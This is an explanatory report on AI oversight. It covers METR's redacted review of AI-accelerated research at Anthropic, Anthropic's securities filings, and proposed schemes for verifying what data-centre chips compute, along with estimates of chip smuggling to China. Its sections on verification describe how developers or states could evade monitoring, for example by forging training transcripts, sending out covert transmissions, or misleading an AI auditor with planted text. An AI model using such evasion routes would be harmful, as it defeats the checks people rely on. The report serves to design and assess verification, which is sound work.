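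Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to remove the same passages, and readers can't tell which led to a given redaction. The redactions also cover some of the most important questions. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted text, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are missing. The analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue, is also missing. The published evidence therefore supports the estimate of pace reasonably well but gives readers almost no way to judge the cause.

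More readers might have helped make sense of the hidden evidence. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes's report on the arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, but nobody else can repeat this test.

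Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which she described as highly commercially sensitive. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

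The worry about helping rivals is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one against showing it in confidence to a legislature or a government institute. Each extra reader still adds some risk of a leak. House of Commons committees can call for documents but have little practical power to punish a company that refuses. The US Congress has more power over an American company, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

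Anthropic decided whether to invite METR, what METR could see and what it could publish. The evaluators that California's AB 1 would place in labs would not need an invitation, nor would those in Amodei's plan for federal legislation. METR's estimate also covers the pace inside only one company.

### What Anthropic told investors

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. To do this in the United States, a company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic had a commercial reason to discuss automated research there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of the business plan. The company warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

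In early November an amended version disclosed that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR published its assessment on 5 November. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. But Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not concede in the amendment that its current models were the reason.

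A falsehood in a registration statement can be very expensive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement, when it took effect, was false about a material fact (one important to a reasonable investor) or left out a material fact needed to avoid misleading them. Buyers do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors, the executives who sign the statement and the banks that underwrite the sale can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Wilful falsehood is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

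A voluntary risk report creates much less legal exposure than an S-1 registration statement. Members of the public who are misled by the report have no comparable right to sue. Investors can sometimes sue for fraud over statements made outside a registration statement, but they must prove intent or recklessness. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to check statements in an S-1 against the company's internal records, and plaintiffs can demand those records in court if a statement turns out to be wrong.

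This can do only so much about secrecy. Section 11 applies to the text in force when the registration takes effect, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, still postponed that date. A forecast about future models is also harder to challenge than a claim about existing ones, because it can be sincere and still turn out wrong. Most importantly, the law compensates buyers for losses. Investors who discover that a company was further ahead than it admitted may find that their shares are worth more than they paid, so they have nothing to sue for. The threat of a lawsuit therefore discourages companies from exaggerating their progress more than from hiding it. Developers that raise money privately and state projects don't have to file an S-1 at all.

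### Faster research on the same chips

An inspector counting Anthropic's chips could have missed the acceleration if it came from better algorithms. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company doubles its training compute, and better algorithms make each unit of that compute twice as effective, so its effective compute grows fourfold. To progress twice as fast, the company must fit two such years into one and grow its effective compute sixteenfold. If its training compute still only doubles, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of eight, or three doublings instead of one, and the inspector would see the same growth in chips as in the ordinary year.

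Cotra uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She thinks algorithmic progress would have to run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, but widens the range to two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Because later discoveries are harder to make than early ones, Cotra guesses that it takes about ten times as much.

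Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times. This agreement gives only limited support, because METR expressed doubts in May about surveys of this kind and Cotra's own number depends heavily on the simple model. The direction of the argument is better supported than the exact number. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance speeds up only the research work and does not by itself give the company more chips or data.

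An outside observer would have had a harder time than the example suggests, because Anthropic was also buying compute rapidly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $895.4 billion of compute commitments in the amended filing. Anyone tracking those contracts could reasonably have attributed later product improvements to the new chips. To separate the two causes, METR needed Anthropic's training records, its internal test scores and conversations with its researchers.

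The AI systems that do the research also run on chips, so the acceleration must leave some trace in how a company uses its hardware. An inspector who could distinguish internal research from work for customers might see research take up a growing share of the company's computing. Distinguishing them would require checking what the chips were computing, and the inspector would still learn only how much AI labour the company had used, not what it had discovered.

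## How a data centre could prove what its chips computed

The simplest way to find out how a company uses its chips is to audit the records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report twice a year how much compute each customer used, with allocation logs and bills to support the figures. In Europe, such a report would have exposed the developer that rented 20,000 H100s without telling the Commission. It would not have shown what the developer trained, and it would be worthless if the cloud company were helping to hide the work. Rival states have to plan for that possibility, since a government can order every company on its territory to lie. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the computation itself without revealing the developer's model or data.

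### Four things a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors, sets out what a complete check would involve. A company or state declares which AI chips it has and what it does with them. A verifier, such as a foreign government or an international agency, then has to establish that:

- *The declarations are accurate.* A company that reports a month of serving customers did not spend the month training a model.
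- *The declared work obeys the rules.* An honest report can describe something forbidden, such as running a model that has not had the required safety tests.
- *The declared clusters did nothing else.* A true account of 80% of the chips says nothing about the other 20%.
- *There are no undeclared clusters.* Another warehouse full of chips would make the rest of the exercise pointless.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and would choose the easiest, so Baker and colleagues judge a scheme by its weakest check. Most of the technical designs deal with declared clusters. To find undeclared clusters, a verifier would have to trace chips from the factory onwards, and its inventory would lack chips that smugglers have already moved.

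Baker and colleagues limit their framework to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below California's. This limit exempts universities, small companies and people with gaming computers, but it also leaves out most fine-tuning and any use of a dangerous model that needs only a few machines. Baker and colleagues think verification could give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They do not expect it to prevent violations indefinitely, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability.

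### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could cover all four checks, so using several would provide backups.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip keeps a signed record of its own work | The verifier may not trust the chip's designer or manufacturer |
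| Network taps | Devices on the cables copy or fingerprint the data that passes between machines | The fastest links are hard to tap |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, and trusted computers compare the readings with the declared work | Very different computations can produce similar readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and perhaps earn a reward | A loyal, closely watched team may stay silent |
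| Interviews | The verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

A record made inside the chip would give the most direct evidence. But manufacturers design AI chips mainly for speed, and the chips' security features have a poor track record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant security features of its own and AMD's products. Some flaws can't be fixed after a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

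Engineers could add external sensors to existing chips, but the readings are difficult to interpret. A chip may run at less than 1% of its peak speed or at around 90%, depending on the task and the software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. Rerunning the declared work under tight restrictions reduced that figure to about 6%.

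The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a large violation would normally have many witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company regularly send its relevant staff to an office secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that managers could not tell who had reported something. Staff could also check the company's declarations about their own work and point out errors. This would help engineers who know what a cluster did but not what the company told the verifier. It would help less if AI systems took over most of the research, as Kokotajlo expects, although people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

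### Shavit's scheme for rerunning a training run

The main technical idea is to make the developer keep a record of its computation and then repeat randomly chosen parts of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) works this out for large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from pieces of data. Changing the data even slightly produces a different hash, so a developer that hands over the hash of a file has committed itself to the file's contents without revealing them.

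The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and records a hash of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript", which contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. It gives the verifier hashes of these.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the recorded hashes.
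4. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each recorded hash. On computers that both sides trust, the verifier picks a few pairs of consecutive saved weights, repeats the training between them and checks that the result comes close to the later copy.
5. Programs on the same computers check whether the run followed the rules, for example by adding up its compute or testing the finished model.

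Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, but repeating a few randomly chosen segments takes much less. The developer submits the hashes before it knows which segments the verifier will choose, so it cannot concentrate on making those segments look right.

Inspectors could catch a very large training run by checking a small fraction of the world's chips. Suppose the world had ten million H100s and each recorded a hash every ten days on average. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly above California's threshold, would occupy about 49,000 of them, or one in 200, for 30 days at full speed. Shavit calculates that about 6,000 random inspections a year, or 500 a month, would give a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of its end. But catching a run the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would require 2.4 million inspections a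 year. For a run of 10^25 FLOP on chips three times as fast, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

A hash recorded before a run reaches the legal limit is not evidence of a breach, because the developer could have stopped the run at that point. The calculation therefore guarantees the stated odds only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors could compensate by setting their own target at half the legal limit.

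The scheme's main unsolved problem is that a developer might forge a convincing transcript of a permitted run that ends in the recorded weights. Shavit adapted his method from "proof of learning", a technique for showing who trained a model. Other researchers had already defeated the original version of that technique. A state has more to spend on a forgery than someone falsely claiming a model as their own, and it has the true transcript to work from. Shavit proposes that developers commit to the data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. This would not work when the model generates its own data during training, a method that has become much more important since 2023. Baker and colleagues list other tests, such as checking that each saved model has memorised its most recent training data best. These tests would make forgery harder,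 but nobody has proved that they make it impossible.

Shavit's scheme also depends on hardware that may not exist. Many chips already in use lack the features needed to keep a trustworthy log, and two rival states would have to agree on a set of computers for the reruns.

### A design for states that distrust each other's chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, describes a system designed to work without trustworthy AI chips or jointly trusted computers. Cankaya wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. The system would leave the AI chips as they are and monitor the cables that connect them to the outside world.

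Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The question reaches a group of servers through a cable fitted with a network tap, which hashes all the traffic in both directions without interpreting it. The verifier receives the hashes, while the company keeps the traffic and a log of what each part contains.

Some weeks later, the verifier picks hashes at random, including one that covers this question. The company must put the corresponding traffic into an auditing room inside its own data centre. The computers in this room are air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks apart from a few closely controlled links. They confirm that the traffic produces the hash the verifier already holds, then run the declared model on the question and check that it gives the same answer. Finally, they check the exchange against the rules, for instance by looking up the model on a list of approved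 ones, and send only a short verdict out of the room.

The company fails the audit if it cannot supply the traffic or if the traffic it supplies does not match the hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the verifier investigates, because the company may have lied about its work or there may be a technical fault.

Cankaya has good reasons for avoiding jointly trusted chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding circuits by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that the change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

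Under his design, each side trusts only its own computers. The auditing room would contain at least three small clusters, one chosen by the company or state under inspection, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and they release a verdict only if they agree. A cheat would have to corrupt all three in the same way to produce a false verdict. An ordinary AI chip that nobody trusts can do the heavy computation of rerunning the model, because the simpler computer controlling it does not give it the company's claimed answer. A sabotaged chip would therefore have to do the calculation correctly to get the right answer.

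The network tap needs a similar safeguard, since it handles the company's secrets and the verifier relies on it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses glass splitters that send an identical copy of the tap's output to each side. The company computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and can see at once if the tap sends anything extra. Both sides must inspect the splitters and some other optical parts, but this should be manageable because the parts contain no processors or software.

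The taps make it difficult to get results out of the monitored area, though they do not stop anyone from running a hidden model inside it. The taps work only if the cables are the only way out, so Cankaya assumes guards, cameras, and sensors for radio and sound signals. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold secret transmissions below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That limit would protect against some kinds of secret development, because at one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than 250 years to leave the building. It would be much worse at containing the ideas a hidden model produced, since a ten-page description of a better algorithm would take about four minutes.

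### Getting the same answer twice

All these reruns depend on an honest computation giving the same result when repeated. AI chips often appear to give different results, because they round at every step and the order of the steps affects the rounding. To three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is too small to change the rounded total. If the chip first adds 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model performs billions of such additions, and the software may change their order depending on how many requests it handles at once.

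The usual response is to accept results that are close enough, as Shavit's scheme does for training. But a tolerance gives a dishonest operator some room to hide data or extra work in differences that look like rounding errors.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness in inference has causes that an auditor can record and reproduce. He ran language models on rented Nvidia chips with widely used software. The results matched to the last bit, even across different physical chips, as long as he used the same type of chip, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of simultaneous requests. The only truly random results came from a few programs for running models in a compressed number format, and in the case he examined, switching to a different program for the same format removed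 the randomness.

Only one of these conditions, the number of simultaneous requests, changes while a model is running. The operator therefore has to log only one extra integer for each forward pass, the calculation that usually produces one new word or part of a word for each request. An earlier method made results independent of the number of requests but reduced the work a chip could do by about 20%. DeepSeek has since reported a similar method with very little slowdown.

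Cankaya also wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four Nvidia chips (the L40, L40S, A100 and H100) round numbers. It correctly predicted every bit of the results in a full pass through a model with four billion weights. A verifier could therefore check the output of an H100 without owning one or trusting Nvidia. The software is a proof of concept not yet optimised for speed, but this may be acceptable if the verifier checks only a small sample.

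These experiments covered only inference, so they do not show that a verifier could reproduce months of training on thousands of chips as exactly. Some evidence about training is encouraging. In the training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, random variation was small compared with the signs of a false record, and Google has reported training a version of Gemini on fully deterministic infrastructure.

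### What engineers have built so far

A zero-knowledge proof is another way to check inference. This cryptographic technique would let a company show, without revealing the weights, that a declared model produced an output. The verifier's computers would then not have to handle the company's secrets, so the auditing room would be unnecessary. Cankaya treats this as a second option because the proofs still take a lot of computation. They also work with whole numbers, so they do not yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

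| Component | Current state | Cost or slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reruns of inference | Tested with common software on several Nvidia chips | One logged integer per forward pass |
| Software that imitates Nvidia chips | Tested on a model with four billion weights | Not yet optimised |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Demonstrated on models with up to 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one A100 for a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) |
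| Devices that remove hidden messages from network traffic | Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable switch | A version fit for a treaty does not exist |
| Network tap that needs no jointly trusted processor | Design only | A few months' work for a small team of engineers, according to its designers |
| Auditing room with three independent clusters | Design only; arms-control researchers have built simpler equivalents for nuclear warheads | Unknown |

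Ordinary network taps are a mature technology. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic in Frankfurt. But nobody has reported a working version of Cankaya's whole system, let alone one that has withstood a state's best hackers. He wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Measurements so far suggest that logging will not be the expensive part. Guarding and shielding the buildings and storing the traffic may cost much more, though how much is uncertain.

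### How many records to check

A verifier can check only a tiny part of what a data centre does. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. But the number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, and hardly on the total number of records.

Let *f* be the share of records that are false. A randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* checks all miss the false ones with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

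1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks give a 26% chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95%. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of records that are false. The table shows how much work could be hidden in a fleet of 200,000 H100s if every record represented the same amount of computing and the chips ran at 40% utilisation.

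| False share of records | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Equivalent number of chips | Hidden computing in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 200 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 20 | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

A company that falsified 1% of its records could hide a training run above the European threshold each year, but 0.1% would not be enough. A verifier making 300 checks a day would make 3,000 in ten days and almost 110,000 in a year, so even a company that falsified 0.1% of its records every day would probably be caught within two weeks.

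Even zero-knowledge proofs become practical at these rates. One A100 can produce about 108 proofs a day for the 13-billion-weight model, so 28 of them, or 0.014% of the fleet, could produce 3,000. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as long if the trend measured on smaller models continues, so the same number of proofs would require 280 A100s.

The formula depends on several assumptions that a real audit might not meet. The company must commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, and the verifier must choose them at random. The checks must also detect every false record they examine. If they detect only half, the verifier needs twice as many checks, or about 600 if 1% of the records are false.

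Honest records must pass, too. If technical faults make one honest record in a thousand fail, 3,000 checks will produce three false alarms on average, and the verifier will often investigate innocent companies. A real violation would then be easier to dismiss as another fault.

Most importantly, the records must cover everything the chips did. The formula gives the chance of finding a false record, but sampling records can't reveal work that was never recorded. Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If only one request in a million is forbidden, such as a request for instructions for a weapon, the verifier would need about three million checks for a 95% chance of finding one. A training transcript may also be false in only a few places, so Baker and colleagues recommend running some low-compute tests on every segment as well as rerunning a few segments chosen at random.

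### Keeping the developer's secrets

The designs try to protect model weights and other secrets by letting a lot of information into the auditing computers and very little out. In arms control, the US-built systems TRIS and CIVET follow the same principle. They measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead and show the inspector only whether it passes, because the full measurement would reveal how the warhead works.

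The verifier may want secrecy as well, since a company that knows the exact tests can prepare for them. Some chips offer "confidential computing", which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests this way with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But confidential computing depends on the chips' security features, so it has the weaknesses that led Cankaya to avoid relying on those features.

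Even a very short verdict can leak information, because a verifier's computer could deliberately report a fault, and each fault can convey one bit. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. He would be much stricter about leaks from the auditing room than from the rest of the data centre, because the verifier's computers would handle model weights and customers' messages there. If every data centre has its own auditing room, no secret has to leave the site, but there are more rooms to guard.

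Verification could also threaten customers' privacy. To answer a challenge, the company must keep their conversations, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the agreement requires. A state that controlled the auditing software could search those conversations for information unrelated to AI safety. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could concentrate information and power, and would limit it to large-scale computing.

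The better a design protects secrets, the less it provides the kind of openness Kokotajlo wants. Two governments could satisfy each other that their projects obeyed a treaty while the public in both countries learned nothing about what the models could do. Outside scientists cannot criticise a safety case if all they see is a verdict of "compliant". A legislature could require the auditing program to publish more, such as the total compute of each training run or the model's scores on agreed tests. This would be technically possible, but the company and its government would have to accept it.

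### Training spread over several sites

Inference is fairly easy to enclose. A group of a few hundred chips can run a large model by itself, so the verifier only has to watch the cables that leave the group. Training may use many thousands of chips that constantly exchange model updates, so the verifier has to either treat the whole cluster as one enclosed area or tap the much faster links inside it. A tap that stored everything from a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to record a random sample.

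Developers can also split a training run between several data centres. If all of them are declared and have taps, this adds work but leaves no obvious gap, because the updates sent between sites pass through the taps. To repeat a step, the verifier would need records from every site involved, and sites in different countries would need compatible rules.

Undeclared sites are a more serious problem. Baker and colleagues count all the chips one organisation controls, wherever they are, as a single cluster, so using many small buildings would not exempt a developer from the rules. Inspectors would still have to find the buildings, but a register that tracked every chip from the factory to its destruction would work regardless of the buildings' size. Whistleblowers could also help, because a scattered project needs people at every site.

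Several owners might also contribute a few chips each to a joint project, so that inspectors would find little at any one of them. Shavit proposes sampling from all the world's chips as if one company owned them, which takes many more inspections and is probably practical only for the largest training runs. If training ever worked well on thousands of ordinary home computers, neither taps nor chip records would help much. Baker and colleagues think the verifier would then have to rely on people to reveal the training.

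### When an accurately described computation may be forbidden

Even if a verifier succeeded in all of this and knew exactly which model a company trained, on which data and for how long, it would still have to decide whether the company had done anything wrong. This is easy if the rule limits total compute or requires approved models, but many rules that governments care about are less precise. Cankaya's examples include a ban on covert influence campaigns and a requirement that advanced models reason in language people can follow.

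Fixed tests are predictable but may miss what their designers did not foresee. Human auditors can follow up anything odd, but a company may not want a rival state's experts to remember its algorithms. AI auditors could be more flexible than fixed tests, and the two sides could erase the auditors' memory afterwards. One proposed AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It may be vulnerable to text in those files written to mislead it. In an early demonstration, another AI inspector, built on Claude, used data such as power consumption and temperature to tell training from inference, which is much simpler than judging whether a piece of research is dangerous.

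Algorithmic progress may be the hardest case. Even METR's researchers, working inside Anthropic, were unsure how to interpret much of their evidence. Auditors would have to decide whether an experiment was a routine improvement or a large step towards AGI, using a definition that both sides had agreed on before anyone saw the result. Retained records would help, because if a method later turned out to be important, the verifier could return to the old hashes with better tests. A company planning to cheat would have to guess what those tests might find.

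The verifier also needs permission to inspect the data centre. Within one country, a legislature could make taps and audits a condition of running a large data centre. In another country, they require that state's consent, and *How to Catch a GPU* excludes such questions of law, commerce and sovereignty from its analysis. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. This works only if the state agreed to the audits beforehand and other states will act on the refusal.

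Ambiguous results would be common, at least at first. A hash may fail to match because of fraud, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken intelligence assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on weak technical evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster and partial penalties.

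Even a proven violation may not show whether the company that rented the chips deceived its cloud provider and government or had their help. Baker and colleagues would require providers and governments to report violations on their own chips or territory. If a foreign inspector then found a large forbidden run that they had not reported, this would suggest that they were involved.

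## Chip smuggling to China: how much compute escapes tracking

Taps and audits work only on chips that the verifier knows about. Nobody has tried to track every AI chip, but since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China. This is the closest existing test of whether a government can keep large amounts of compute out of unauthorised hands. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, mostly in shipments that no prosecutor or journalist has identified.

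The Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it added the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed this in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, have always needed a licence. China does not enforce these rules, and reselling controlled chips there is legal.

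### Two ways to count smuggled chips

A smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore estimates total smuggling twice, once from the chips that went missing and once from the chips on sale in China.

Epoch AI collected smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and investigative journalism, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Nearly 90% of this total comes from two cases, one involving servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all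 of Megaspeed's missing chips. It takes about 20% off the whole list for inaccurate reporting, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

Epoch AI estimates smuggling from the chips on sale by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each. Values near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, so the total would be about 146,000. The full model allows for a few very large sellers, which raise the estimate.

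These inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows the uncertainty in the result. The estimate from missing chips has a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate from chips on sale is about 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the two, giving more weight to the missing chips because indictments contain specific quantities, and gets 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

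That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The combined interval is narrower than either of the originals, partly because of the averaging itself. But averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent, and the two counts share several cases.

### How the detection rate changes the total

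The least certain input is the detection rate, the share of smuggled compute that investigators or journalists have found. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%, though one of its notes gives 60% as the upper end. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on detection rates for other hidden offences, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose all their earlier shipments.

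A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this guess. Three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. Taking off 20% for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the total:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled | Never detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e | 1.35 million |
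| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 80% | About 190,000 | About 40,000 |

The top and bottom rows roughly match the ends of Epoch AI's interval for missing chips. The last column matters most for ruling out a covert project. Even at 80% detection, the undetected chips would equal eight clusters of 5,000 H100s, each able to exceed the European training threshold in 90 days. At 25% detection, they would equal 90 such clusters. Any plan for catching covert projects, including AI 2040, has to start by estimating how much compute is already missing.

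### Earlier estimates

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares these figures with its own:

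| Quantity smuggled | Earlier estimate (90% interval) | Epoch AI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips in 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e in both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in chips because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved newer models. It assumes Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, partly because the *Financial Times* found they were the most popular model on the Chinese grey market.

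The three estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about vendors from CNAS. As a cruder check, CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

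### How the known cases came to light

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China, according to *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026). The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Sun's plea establishes that there was a conspiracy and that he was part of it, but the $2.5 billion is still the prosecution's figure.

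Epoch AI notes that a long time passed between the Commerce Department's decision to hold Supermicro's shipments to the suspected front company and the public indictment. Officials may now know of other cases that are missing from any public count. Admissions support much smaller quantities than Epoch AI's list does. A plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China, about 0.6% of the list's total.

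The allegations against Megaspeed are less well established. They began when Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's inspections of its sites had found equipment equal to only about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e. Chips that inspectors did not see may still be in a warehouse rather than smuggled. In October 2025, a letter from Senator Cotton's office cited a report that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

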